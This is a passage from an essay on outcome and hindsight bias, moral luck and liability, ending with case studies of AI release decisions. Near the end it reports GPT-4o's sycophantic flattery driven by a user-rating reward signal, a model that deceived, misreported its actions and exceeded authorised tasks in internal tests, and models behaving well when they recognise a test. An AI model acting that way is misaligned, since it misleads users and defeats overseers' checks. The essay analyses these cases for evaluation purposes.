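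This may be partly because the questions were worded differently. Baron and Hershey told their students to rate "the quality of thinking that went into" each decision, whereas the online survey asked people to evaluate the decision. People had also just given their ratings when they answered, and may have wanted to be consistent. But some of them may sincerely hold something like the objective standard. If so, their ratings meet their own standard, and persuading them that they are wrong would require the arguments about Jackson's drug case rather than another experiment. However, only about 16% mentioned the outcome when they explained their ratings, so many seem not to have noticed how much it influenced them.

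Toubia and colleagues also had a language model imitate each respondent, based on that person's answers to other questions. The imitations' ratings of the operation were all favourable and did not differ significantly between the two versions. This is poor evidence that language models judge decisions without outcome bias, because the model was predicting what particular people would say, and the lower risk in the failure version could have hidden an effect of the outcome. The model's answers may also simply have favoured medicine. About 45% of the real respondents refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death but prevented a flu with a 10% risk, compared with 4% of the imitations.

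### Hindsight bias

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the probabilities and have to estimate them after the event. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments tested whether knowing the result distorts those estimates. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, people read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were given no ending, and others were given one of four endings at random, so most of this second group read a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

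People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Those told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory 38%, compared with 21% among people who weren't told the outcome. Across several events and groups of students, being told that an outcome had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

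The ending also affected which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". People rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 on a seven-point scale if they thought the British had won and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Similarly, Baron and Hershey suspected that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found some support for this when physicians made the decision but none when patients did, so this shift in attention cannot fully explain outcome bias.

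A rise in the estimates is not necessarily an error, since by Hedden's argument people can learn from an ending what the facts supported. By the formula given earlier, a rise of 10.8 points from 25% would be reasonable for someone whose uncertainty about what the passage supported had a standard deviation of about 16 points. That much doubt about an obscure war is not absurd. Fischhoff conceded that his subjects might have learned something from the endings, but he doubted that this explained the rise.

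His next two experiments are harder to explain away. He asked people who knew an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it, and later to estimate what people who didn't know it had said. In both cases, they overestimated how likely the ending would have seemed. They apparently did not realise how much knowing it had changed their view. This may make it harder to learn from the past, because a person who thinks she would have seen a disaster coming has little reason to change how she makes forecasts.

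Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a replication database, lists one success and two failures. The success repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect size of 0.60. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, also looked at symptoms of depression. The large success is reassuring, but the effect may be less dependable in this task than its fame suggests.

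### Whether one bias causes the other

Hindsight bias could produce harsh judgements of decisions even if people had no outcome bias. Someone who hears that a patient died might overestimate how foreseeable the death was, and then blame the surgeon for ignoring an obvious danger. The experiments on the heart operation stated the risk to prevent this, so their results suggest that outcomes also influence ratings directly.

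In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch (2015) examined how people's ratings of a decision relate to both the success of the result and how foreseeable it seems. About two weeks after the 2012 Games, 282 people in Britain and Germany rated how successful the Games had been, how foreseeable that was, and how good the International Olympic Committee's decision to choose London had been. On four-point scales, each extra point for success was associated with a decision rating about 0.6 points higher. Each extra point for the foreseeability of a good result was associated with a decision rating 0.15 points higher in Britain and 0.23 points higher in Germany. The indirect effect, in which success makes the result seem more foreseeable and this in turn improves the decision rating, was only 0.03 or 0.04 and not statistically significant.

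The two effects therefore seem largely separate, at least in this case. But the study did not randomly assign people to a good or bad Olympics, and someone who loves sport or London might rate everything highly. The study also does not show that the ratings were biased. The Committee had inspected the candidate cities and knew far more than the public did, so a successful Games was fair evidence that it had chosen well.

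Blank and colleagues also point out that "decision" can mean either the process of choosing or the whole episode, including how it ended. After an excellent meal, people say that having the fish was a good decision, and nobody thinks they are praising their own reasoning. Blank and colleagues' respondents seemed to separate the two meanings. Answers about whether the Committee had been fair, open and responsible went together, while answers about whether London was "a good decision" overall formed a separate group. Some apparent outcome bias in surveys may therefore come from people interpreting the question differently. The experiment with the decks largely avoids this problem because it asked people whom they would trust to choose for them.

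### Basketball coaches

Professional coaches have strong reasons to judge their decisions well, and close games provide a natural experiment in how well they do it. A team that loses by one point has usually played about as well as a team that wins by one, so a coach should respond to the two results in nearly the same way.

Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, first reported that coaches in American football revise their strategy more after narrow losses than after narrow wins. The published version found the same among professional basketball coaches, even when they should have expected to lose and when the loss was due to factors beyond the team's control. In Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*, Price writes that the data covered more than 20,000 games and that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than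 after a close win. The 17% is a relative difference, so a coach who made changes after 20 of every 100 close wins would make them after about 23 of every 100 close losses. *Replication* (2023), in the *Journal of Economic Psychology*, confirmed the finding.

This study of coaches is some of the best evidence that the bias matters in practice, and it concerns people reviewing their *own* decisions, which Baron and Hershey did not test. According to BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again*, the researchers estimated that hasty adjustments led to about one extra loss per team each season, and every coach in their sample showed the bias.

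However, a coach who changes his line-up may not believe that the old one was a mistake. Owners and fans also judge by results, and he may want them to see him doing something, which could be a sensible response to their outcome bias. Still, narrow defeats lead to line-up changes that narrow wins do not, even though both results are mostly luck.

### Remedies

Knowing that outcomes are irrelevant doesn't seem to stop people from letting them affect their judgments of decisions. The students in 1988 and the 44 people in the replication accepted the principle and still gave higher ratings after successes. In Fischhoff's experiments, asking people to ignore what they knew did not work either, and general warnings about hindsight bias have little effect.

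Directing attention to the decision-maker may help more. Aiyer and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers made the decision-maker's intentions more salient before asking for an evaluation. This is promising, but it would be better to emphasise what evidence the decision-maker had and how they used it, because even managers who skip a test may sincerely want their customers to be safe.

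Considering both outcomes together might also reduce the bias. The students in the first experiment rated the same operation with a good and a bad ending, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Their ratings of the physician differed by 0.90 between the two endings, compared with 1.36 in the replication, where nobody saw both. For the patient, the differences were 0.25 and 0.86. This is weak evidence because the two groups differed in other ways, but a reviewer can easily do something similar. Before criticising a decision that went badly, she can write down what she would have said if it had gone well.

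The most dependable remedy is to judge the decision before learning the result. Fischhoff's subjects who read no ending could not be influenced by one. Organisations can do something similar by removing the outcome from a file before review, but this works only if the reviewer cannot guess it. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, and a reviewer who receives only failures will soon notice. The organisation would have to include some successes, which would also give it a chance to find reckless decisions that happened to work.

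When the file is incomplete, hiding the outcome from a reviewer can withhold useful information, because the result might have revealed that the decision-maker knew more than the records show. The reviewer could avoid most of this problem by recording a judgement before learning the result, then changing it only if she can explain what she learned from the result about the evidence at the time. A patient's death alone would not be a reason to change the judgement.

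## Blame, liability and reward after the fact

Once people know how a decision turned out, they still have to settle whom to blame, who pays for the damage and who gets a bonus. The outcome can matter to all three questions even when it is no evidence of whether the decision was sound.

### Two reckless drivers

Nagel imagines a man who has drunk too much and whose car swerves onto the pavement. If nobody is there, he has committed a fairly minor offence, and people will reproach him mildly. If pedestrians are in his path, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably face a manslaughter charge. He is equally reckless in both cases and has no control over who is out walking.

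Most people blame a careless driver who kills someone more than an equally careless driver who doesn't, but most also think that nobody deserves extra blame for something they couldn't control. Nagel thought we can't comfortably give up either idea, and that in a sense the problem has no solution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2025) explains that Zimmerman, who defended the prospective standard, separates the scope of someone's responsibility from its degree. A drunk driver who kills someone is responsible for more things than one who doesn't, because he is responsible for a death as well as for driving drunk. But he is not responsible to a greater degree, so the two drivers are equally blameworthy. The blog post *moral luck vice and culpability* (2009) makes a similar point, that the lucky driver is just as bad a person but there is less to blame him for.

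Hartman, by contrast, argues in *In Defense of Moral Luck* that luck in results can partly determine *how* blameworthy someone is. Nagel suggests that in everyday judgements of negligence, culpability is roughly the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This formula correctly assigns no blame to a faultless driver, however terrible the accident. Taken literally, though, it also assigns none to a drunk driver who hurts nobody, so recklessness must deserve some blame even when it causes no harm.

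Nagel also notes that people can say in advance how their verdict will depend on the result. Someone who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she rushes upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not. This shows that the difference doesn't come just from a change of mood after the event. But Zimmerman can accept this, since "something awful" describes what she has done, and she was equally careless in both cases.

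Some experiments support Zimmerman. The Stanford entry describes studies by Kneer and Machery in which people who compared two agents whose cases differed only in the outcome tended to find them equally blameworthy. People who saw only one of the agents gave more blame when the harm was worse, but almost entirely because they thought that agent had been more negligent. So the intuition that results add to blame may come largely from guesses, perhaps wrong ones, about how careful someone was. That doesn't settle who is right, but it weakens the claim that common sense supports Hartman.

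Zimmerman's view is hard to limit to luck in results. If that kind of luck can't affect how blameworthy someone is, perhaps luck in circumstances can't either. Zimmerman accepts this. In his example, George kills Henry, while Georg would have killed Henrik but was too deaf to hear Henrik's insults. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as blameworthy as George, even though there is nothing Georg is responsible for. This is hard to believe. One could limit the view to luck in results on the grounds that both drivers chose to drive drunk, whereas Georg never chose to shoot anyone, but the Stanford entry warns that it is difficult to find a principled line between kinds of luck.

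Nagel thinks success can justify some political gambles, such as a revolution against a tyrant, much as Williams thought it could justify Gauguin. But he thinks some acts are too bad or too risky for any result to justify, and he allows that one can also judge a decision by what people could have known at the time. By that standard, the two drivers' decisions were equally bad.

### Paying for harm without blame

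Even if both drivers deserve the same blame, only one has a bereaved family to compensate. A duty to compensate requires a loss, and it can arise when nobody was at fault.

In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore through. Sailing would have been reckless. The ship battered the dock, causing $500 in damage. The Minnesota Supreme Court made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense, even though the court accepted that staying at the dock was prudent.

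Insurance removes much of the apparent unfairness when one careless driver owes millions and another, equally careless, owes nothing. If a type of lapse causes a loss of 5 million once in 10,000 times, it costs 500 on average, and drivers can pay roughly that amount through their premiums whether or not their own lapses cause a loss.

Henning Jensen gives a reason to treat the two drivers differently without judging one more blameworthy. Everyone takes some risks, and blaming people fully for all of them would demand more care than anyone could manage, but requiring compensation from those who cause harm helps restore their integrity. Michael Moore objects to a related view, that the driver who kills should feel worse but is no more blameworthy. He thinks that if greater self-blame is appropriate after greater harm, there is no good reason to deny that the driver is more blameworthy. This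 objection has some force against self-blame but much less against compensation, since the shipowner owed $500 even though he had nothing to blame himself for.

Punishment is harder to explain, because it is supposed to express blame. American law generally punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, although the Model Penal Code, an influential draft for state laws, prescribes the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes. David Lewis suggested in 1989 that punishing completed crimes more severely works like a lottery. If one drunken journey in 1,000 kills someone, and only drivers who kill go to prison, for ten years, then every drunk driver runs the same 1 in 1,000 risk of that sentence. In one sense the law treats these drivers alike, though punishing people by lottery may still be unjust.

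### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence case is about how much care someone took. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man who should have been aboard was ashore. Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of harm without it, and *L* is the size of the loss. Juries usually hear about "reasonable care" rather than this formula, but it is a compact version of the prospective standard if *P* is the probability that the evidence supported at the time.

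In the original release-or-test example, testing costs the firm 2 and prevents a loss of 210, the difference between a payoff of 10 and one of −200. For simplicity, suppose customers bear all of this loss. At a 10% risk of a flaw, *P* × *L* is 21, so skipping the test is negligent. At 0.5% it is 1.05, which is less than the cost of testing, so skipping the test isn't negligent even if the product turns out to be flawed. *P* × *L* equals the cost of testing at a risk of about 0.95%, the same break-even point as before.

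Under strict liability, a person or firm must pay for certain harms however careful it was. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting with explosives, and to products with manufacturing defects. At a 0.5% risk, releasing without testing is a sound decision, but a strictly liable firm would still have to compensate any customers who were harmed. In this example, strict liability moves the loss from the customers to the firm, but the firm still does best to release without testing, because it expects to pay 1.05 in compensation and the test costs 2.

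Nagel says that strict liability may have its legal uses but seems irrational as a moral position. One legal use is to keep hindsight from affecting verdicts. If a firm must pay for an accident regardless of fault, the court doesn't have to decide afterward how likely the accident had seemed beforehand. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico 2003) mentions a proposal by Korobkin and Ulen to use strict liability for this reason where the victims could not have taken precautions themselves.

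### The business judgment rule

Company directors get more protection than negligence law would give them. Under the business judgment rule, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, presume that directors informed themselves and acted in good faith for the company's benefit. Unless shareholders can rebut this presumption, a court will not normally ask whether the decision was wise.

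In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery applied the rule to Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on investments linked to risky subprime mortgages. Shareholders argued that the directors had ignored public warnings about the mortgage market. The court dismissed these claims but allowed one about the departing chief executive's generous exit package to go ahead. It reasoned that signs of trouble in the market did not show that the directors had consciously neglected their duties, and that judges are badly placed to decide in hindsight whether a board weighed a business risk correctly.

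The rule exists partly because shareholders often want companies to take risks. Suppose a project has an even chance of gaining 300 or losing 100. It is worth 100 on average, and someone with shares in fifty companies would like all of them to take on projects like it. But directors who had to repay the losses themselves and couldn't keep the gains would turn down every such project.

Directors can lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they don't inform themselves, even if the result looks good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found that directors had breached their duty by approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, without properly studying its value. The price was well above what the shares had been trading for.

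When a director wins under this rule, the court has only declined to second-guess the decision, which may still have been unsound. That is a sensible policy for judges, but it gives a board's own reviewers no reason to stop questioning the decision.

### When the accident is the evidence

Some accidents hardly ever happen unless somebody was careless. In the English case *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street, and he could not say what anyone inside had done wrong. The court allowed him to rely on the accident itself as evidence of carelessness, a doctrine lawyers call *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Wittlin gives other examples, such as a surgical team leaving a sponge inside a patient or a car running off an empty road.

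The doctrine requires that accidents of this kind *ordinarily* result from negligence, so it isn't enough that negligence makes them more likely. In the industry with strict inspections described earlier, most firms with a flawed product had been careful, so a court should not infer negligence from a flaw alone.

A less severe outcome can be stronger evidence of carelessness than a more severe one. A sponge left inside a patient may do less harm than a fatal heart attack after surgery, but it is much better evidence of malpractice, because careful surgeons lose some patients to heart attacks but almost never leave sponges behind.

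Wittlin thinks *res ipsa loquitur* is an extreme case of something more general, and that courts should admit what she calls hindsight evidence more often. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer had shot a driver who, the officer said, reached quickly into his coat as if for a weapon. The driver was unarmed, but a federal appeals court held that the jury should not hear this because the officer hadn't known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

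The dissenters seem to have been right. Suppose there was a 60% chance that the driver had a weapon if the officer's account was accurate, and a 10% chance if it wasn't. A jury that began with even odds on the account's accuracy should, after learning that the driver had no weapon, think there is a 69% chance that the account was inaccurate (0.9/1.3). The jury would be using the outcome to work out what the officer saw, which is different from blaming him for not knowing what was in the coat.

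Hindsight evidence bears only on facts of this kind. It can't show a jury how much risk is acceptable. In one of Wittlin's examples, a treatment costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient, while another costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. The patient's survival or death doesn't show which treatment better balanced cost and benefit.

Like Baron and Hershey, Sanchirico thinks that outcomes are useful evidence when defendants may have known more about the risk than they can or will now reveal. Wittlin adds that admitting outcome evidence encourages defendants to produce better evidence. For example, a firm with good test records has a strong reason to show them to a jury that will draw conclusions from the accident.

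Juries may give too much weight to the outcome. Sanchirico describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski about a city that could pay someone to watch for debris under a bridge in winter. The researchers told people, in effect, that the city should pay for this if the chance of a flood was above 10%. Fewer than a quarter of those deciding in advance thought the chance was that high. Among those acting as jurors, who knew that a flood had happened, significantly more than half held the city responsible.

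Some of this difference may be rational. A juror who estimated the risk from the facts at 7%, give or take five points, could reasonably raise her estimate to 10.6% after a flood, by the formula given earlier (7 + 25/7). But, as with the auditor, the higher estimate is no reason to find the city negligent if it had only the facts and doubts she had before learning of the flood.

American judges can exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Wittlin would leave them that power, but she doesn't think the mere possibility of hindsight bias is enough reason to use it. Her view seems right when the facts are in dispute, but evidence of the outcome adds little when the records are complete, and it can still be misused.

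### Repairs and apologies

After an accident, organisations usually make a change, such as fixing a step, redesigning a part or starting to test. If the change would have made the earlier harm less likely, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using it to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The plaintiff may use it for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it.

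The rule exists partly because people might hesitate to fix a danger if the repair would help someone sue them, and partly because a repair is poor evidence of earlier fault. In an English case of 1869, Baron Bramwell rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before."

A firm can be right to skip a test before an accident and to introduce it afterwards. Suppose its evidence could support either a 0.2% or a 1.2% risk of a flaw, and the firm cannot tell which. The average risk is 0.7%, which makes the expected loss 1.47, so a test that costs 2 isn't worth running. If a product then turns out to be flawed, the firm's estimate for similar products should rise to about 1.06% and the expected loss to 2.2, so it should start testing.

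Repairs made after an accident could still be weak evidence of fault. If 90% of careless firms and 80% of careful ones make changes after an accident, learning that a firm made changes should raise the probability that it was careless from 50% to 53%. Wittlin notes that a later precaution may indicate that the firm already knew it was needed, or only that the firm revised its estimate of the risk after the accident. An investigator with access to the firm's records can find out which.

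The same distinction applies to organisations' statements of regret, including those AI companies make about past releases. "We wish we had tested it" may express only outcome regret. "We had a report warning of this and didn't read it" is an admission, because it reveals what the organisation had in its files at the time. Rule 407 covers measures rather than words, but many American states bar plaintiffs from using a doctor's expression of sympathy as proof of fault. Most of these states still allow explicit admissions of fault as evidence. If courts or the public treated every expression of regret as a confession, organisations would learn to express none, and outsiders would lose the informative admissions too.

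### Paying by results

An employer may want to reward care but be unable to see it. She can see whether the product worked, so she may base pay on that instead.

Suppose a manager would want at least 900 for the effort of testing a product properly, and that proper testing lowers the risk of selling a flawed product from 10% to 1%. If he gets a bonus *b* whenever the product works, he will test if 0.99*b* − 900 is at least 0.90*b*, so the bonus must be at least 10,000. One in a hundred managers who test properly will still miss the bonus through bad luck.

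The employer set the bonus so that this manager would test, and she can be confident that he did. She still has to withhold it, because if she paid whenever she believed the manager had been careful, he would have no reason to be careful. So a lost bonus, like a duty to compensate, can be justified without criticizing the decision.

The economist Bengt Holmström worked out in 1979 what such pay should depend on. According to his informativeness principle, a contract should use any measure that adds information about what the employee did, and ignore any that doesn't. More exactly, if the contract already uses a result *x*, a further measure *y* is worthless when *x* alone contains everything that *x* and *y* together reveal about the employee's action. In the simplest version, with two levels of care, the best pay *w*(*x*) for a result *x* satisfies

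1/*u*′(*w*(*x*)) = λ + μ(1 − *r*(*x*)),

where *r*(*x*) is the likelihood ratio for carelessness, as in the earlier calculations. Here *u*′ is the value to him of a little more money, which falls as his pay rises, and λ and μ are positive constants. Pay should therefore be lower the more strongly a result points to carelessness.

It follows that if the employer can inspect a reliable log of the tests, she should pay the manager for running them and ignore how the product turned out. The outcome then adds no information, and basing pay on it would only expose him to luck. Higher profits also need not earn higher pay. In the original example, only managers who skip the test can earn the top payoff of 10, so an employer who wants them to test should pay more for 8 than for 10.

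Holmström's principle implies that executives' pay should not depend on events that they can't influence and that reveal nothing about their work. In 2001 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested whether companies follow this principle by looking at changes in company performance that came from oil prices, exchange rates and the fortunes of a whole industry. An oil company's chief executive, for example, has little control over the world price of oil. They found that chief executives' pay rose about as much for a dollar gained through this kind of luck as for a dollar of general performance.

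Companies can have reasons to pay executives for luck. When oil prices rise, rival companies may offer more for experienced executives, and a board may want its chief executive to respond quickly. But Bertrand and Mullainathan also found less pay for luck in better-governed companies, such as those with a large shareholder on the board. That fits their suggestion that some executives have too much influence over their own pay, though it doesn't rule out the other explanations.

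### Gambles with other people's losses

Paying by results can encourage bad risks as well as reward luck if the person who gains from success doesn't share in the losses. Suppose the managers in the original example receive a tenth of any profit and pay nothing towards a loss. At a 10% risk of a flaw, they expect 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from releasing without a test and 0.8 from testing. They will therefore release without a test, although the overall expected payoff of doing so is −11. They will prefer this option at any risk below 20%, about twenty times the break-even point.

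If the managers also had to pay a tenth of any loss, their break-even point would be the correct 0.95%. Few managers could afford that, so companies sometimes hold back bonuses for several years and cancel them if something goes wrong. With 3 units of bonus at stake, the managers would release only if the risk was below 5%. That is a large improvement, but the threshold is still about five times too high.

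Firms can have the same incentive. A firm with assets of 50 can't lose more than that, even if it is strictly liable for a much larger loss. Releasing is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 50*p* to the firm, which exceeds 8 whenever the risk is below 3.3%. If the risk is between 0.95% and 3.3%, the firm gains from releasing even though the risk isn't worth taking overall, and its customers bear most of any loss.

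Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer checks how careful the firm is and charges accordingly. A regulator can also require the test. Of every hundred firms that skip it, a penalty for bad results would reach only the ten or so whose products were flawed, but an inspector who checks for the test before release can also stop the other ninety.

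## Judging an organisation's decision to deploy an AI system

The firm in the earlier examples had one set of managers, one file and one estimate of the risk. A company's decision to release an AI model is seldom that simple, because hundreds of people may have contributed to it and perhaps none of them saw all the evidence.

Several weak warnings can add up to a strong one. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious fault. A tester notices something odd that is three times as likely in a faulty update as in a sound one, and an engineer in another team independently notices a different sign of the same strength. Each of them, knowing only one sign, should raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%. Anyone who knew about both should put it at 50%. If the company ought to delay whenever the risk is above 30%, the two signs together justify a delay, although neither would alone.

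To apply the prospective standard to a company, we have to decide which evidence it had. Counting everything any employee knew, including passing doubts, would be too harsh. But if we count only what the chief executive knew, a company could meet the standard by keeping bad news from the chief executive. Mason asks what a reasonable agent would have believed. The natural extension is to ask what evidence a reasonably run company would have collected and given to whoever made the decision.

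Outsiders see only part of the record because the company chooses which tests to describe. They therefore have more reason than the company's own reviewers to treat a bad outcome as a clue to what the rest of the record contains. Executives and lawyers have usually read a company's public statement of regret before it is published, so the statement's value as evidence depends mostly on the facts it discloses.

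Much of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. A heart patient can consider an 8% risk of death and refuse the operation, but someone who loses money to a phishing email that a language model wrote had no say in the model's release and may never have used it. A company that left such losses out of its calculation would understate the stakes, even if its probabilities were accurate.

### GPT-2

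In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI later told a US government agency that the model had seemed very useful, but that it had not been sure whether people could misuse it, for instance to write phishing emails. Nolan (2025) recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academics thought the danger overblown and some suspected a publicity stunt.

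OpenAI knew more by August, when its report cited research at Cornell in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. Automatic methods detected GPT-2's text with an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9%. To see why, suppose that 1% of a million articles are machine-written. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes but also flag 49,500 genuine articles, so 84% of the articles it flagged would be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to 9%.

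Those findings favoured caution, but OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Withholding a model prevents less harm if other people will release an equivalent one anyway. Suppose an immediate full release carries a 3% risk of misuse that does 100 units of harm, releasing in stages does 2 units of harm through delay, and trying the smaller versions first would expose the problem four times out of five. Staging then prevents 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4 units of harm on average, slightly more than the delay causes. If half the harm from misuse would come from other people's copies regardless, staging prevents only 1.2 units and isn't worth the delay.

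OpenAI could learn more at less risk by releasing the smaller versions first and watching what people did with them, which it did. If it had released the full model first and then seen misuse, it could not have recalled the model, because the parameters would already have been public. OpenAI also said in August that findings from its research partners or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the full model. In 2019 hardly anyone had practice at assessing such risks before a release or preventing misuse afterwards. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that releasing in stages is more important when companies are bad at these two tasks.

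When the full model came out in November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the episode to a theory the company had since given up. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden jump, and thought the only way to prepare was to practise on weak systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expects gradual progress, and prefers to release systems and learn from how people use them. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an earlier, blunter wording of the post: "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power".

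Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had been closely involved in planning the GPT-2 release, objected publicly. He denied that any of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and he asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate at the time. He conceded that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but said this did not make it responsible given what people knew then.

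Brundage is right that the harmless result is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose the critics put the risk of serious misuse at 0.5% and OpenAI's staff put it at 5%. The absence of misuse would favour the critics' figure by a factor of 0.995/0.95, or less than 1.05. It is even weaker evidence that an immediate release would have been harmless, because OpenAI released the model in stages.

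OpenAI's argument does not rest only on the outcome. If its caution had depended on a theory that was already unreasonable in 2019, the decision would fail the prospective standard too. But in its own comment to the government agency, the company gave uncertainty about misuse as the reason and did not mention a sudden jump, which supports Brundage's account. Mowshowitz warns that it would be dangerous to conclude that OpenAI did something stupid without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

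The critics in 2019 had arguments that didn't depend on hindsight, but several groups were already copying the model. The decision whether to wait was probably close, and either choice looks defensible. According to Nolan, Brundage saw in the 2025 post the attitude that people need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they act on a concern. That attitude is harder to defend, since a 1% risk was enough to justify a test in the original release-or-test example.

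### GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted "We fell short" and noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

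A longer account followed on 2 May. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually useful for judging the decision, because it describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

| Evidence before the launch | Result | Could it have revealed sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (standard tests of the model's answers) | Generally good | Not reliably, since they were not broad or deep enough |
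| A/B test (comparing versions on a small number of users) | Users seemed to like it | Hardly, since people may like flattery |
| Expert testers' impressions | Some felt the model was "slightly off" | Perhaps, but nobody explicitly flagged it |
| A test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not run one | Yes |

OpenAI should have taken less reassurance from the good results. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training pushed the model towards answers that users liked. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then asked a sample of users whether they liked the updated model, and a flattering model is at least as likely to pass such a test as a sound one.

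A small test can also miss a rare problem that matters a great deal at full scale. If the update had given one user in 10,000 seriously harmful encouragement each week, it would have affected 50,000 of 500 million users weekly. A test on 10,000 users would have had a 37% chance of including no such case.

OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users and now says that this was "the wrong call". That alone could be regret about the outcome, but the company also says it should have paid closer attention to the testers, which is self-reproach. The programmer Willison (2025) agrees and says OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its metrics over its testers. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, is more forgiving. It points out that the checks were fairly extensive, that odd models are common during development, and that relying on a qualitative impression feels risky.

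Which of them is right depends partly on how often testers have such feelings about good updates. Suppose 3% of updates have a serious fault of this kind, a week's check would find it, and a bad launch does 25 times as much harm as waiting that week. Waiting is then worthwhile if the risk is above 4%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises the estimated risk from 3% to 8.5%, and the company should wait. If they feel uneasy about half of the sound ones, the estimate rises only to 3.6%, and launching is reasonable. OpenAI doesn't give these rates. Without them, "slightly off" may sound like a clear warning only because we know what happened next.

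The missing test for sycophancy is better evidence of a mistake than the bad launch is. OpenAI says that people there had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI also had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made that work part of the launch process. Researchers elsewhere had been publishing tests for sycophancy since 2022. So the company knew about the danger and could have checked for it with little effort, which would be true even if users had never complained.

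### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to trade persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

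When a company withholds an AI model, nobody can observe whether that prevented harm. Suppose a hundred companies each withhold a model that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. About five of them prevented a disaster and about 95 gave up some revenue without preventing one, but none can tell which group it is in. The managers who skipped a test at least found out whether their product was flawed. People can judge a company that withholds a model only on the evidence it had, and critics can always say the danger was imaginary.

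A failed safety test is usually stronger evidence about a model than a pass, because a model may behave well when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that one model in five has a serious tendency to exceed its authority, and that models with this tendency pass a test half the time while the others pass 99% of the time. A pass lowers the probability that a model has the tendency from 20% to 11%, whereas a failure raises it to 93%.

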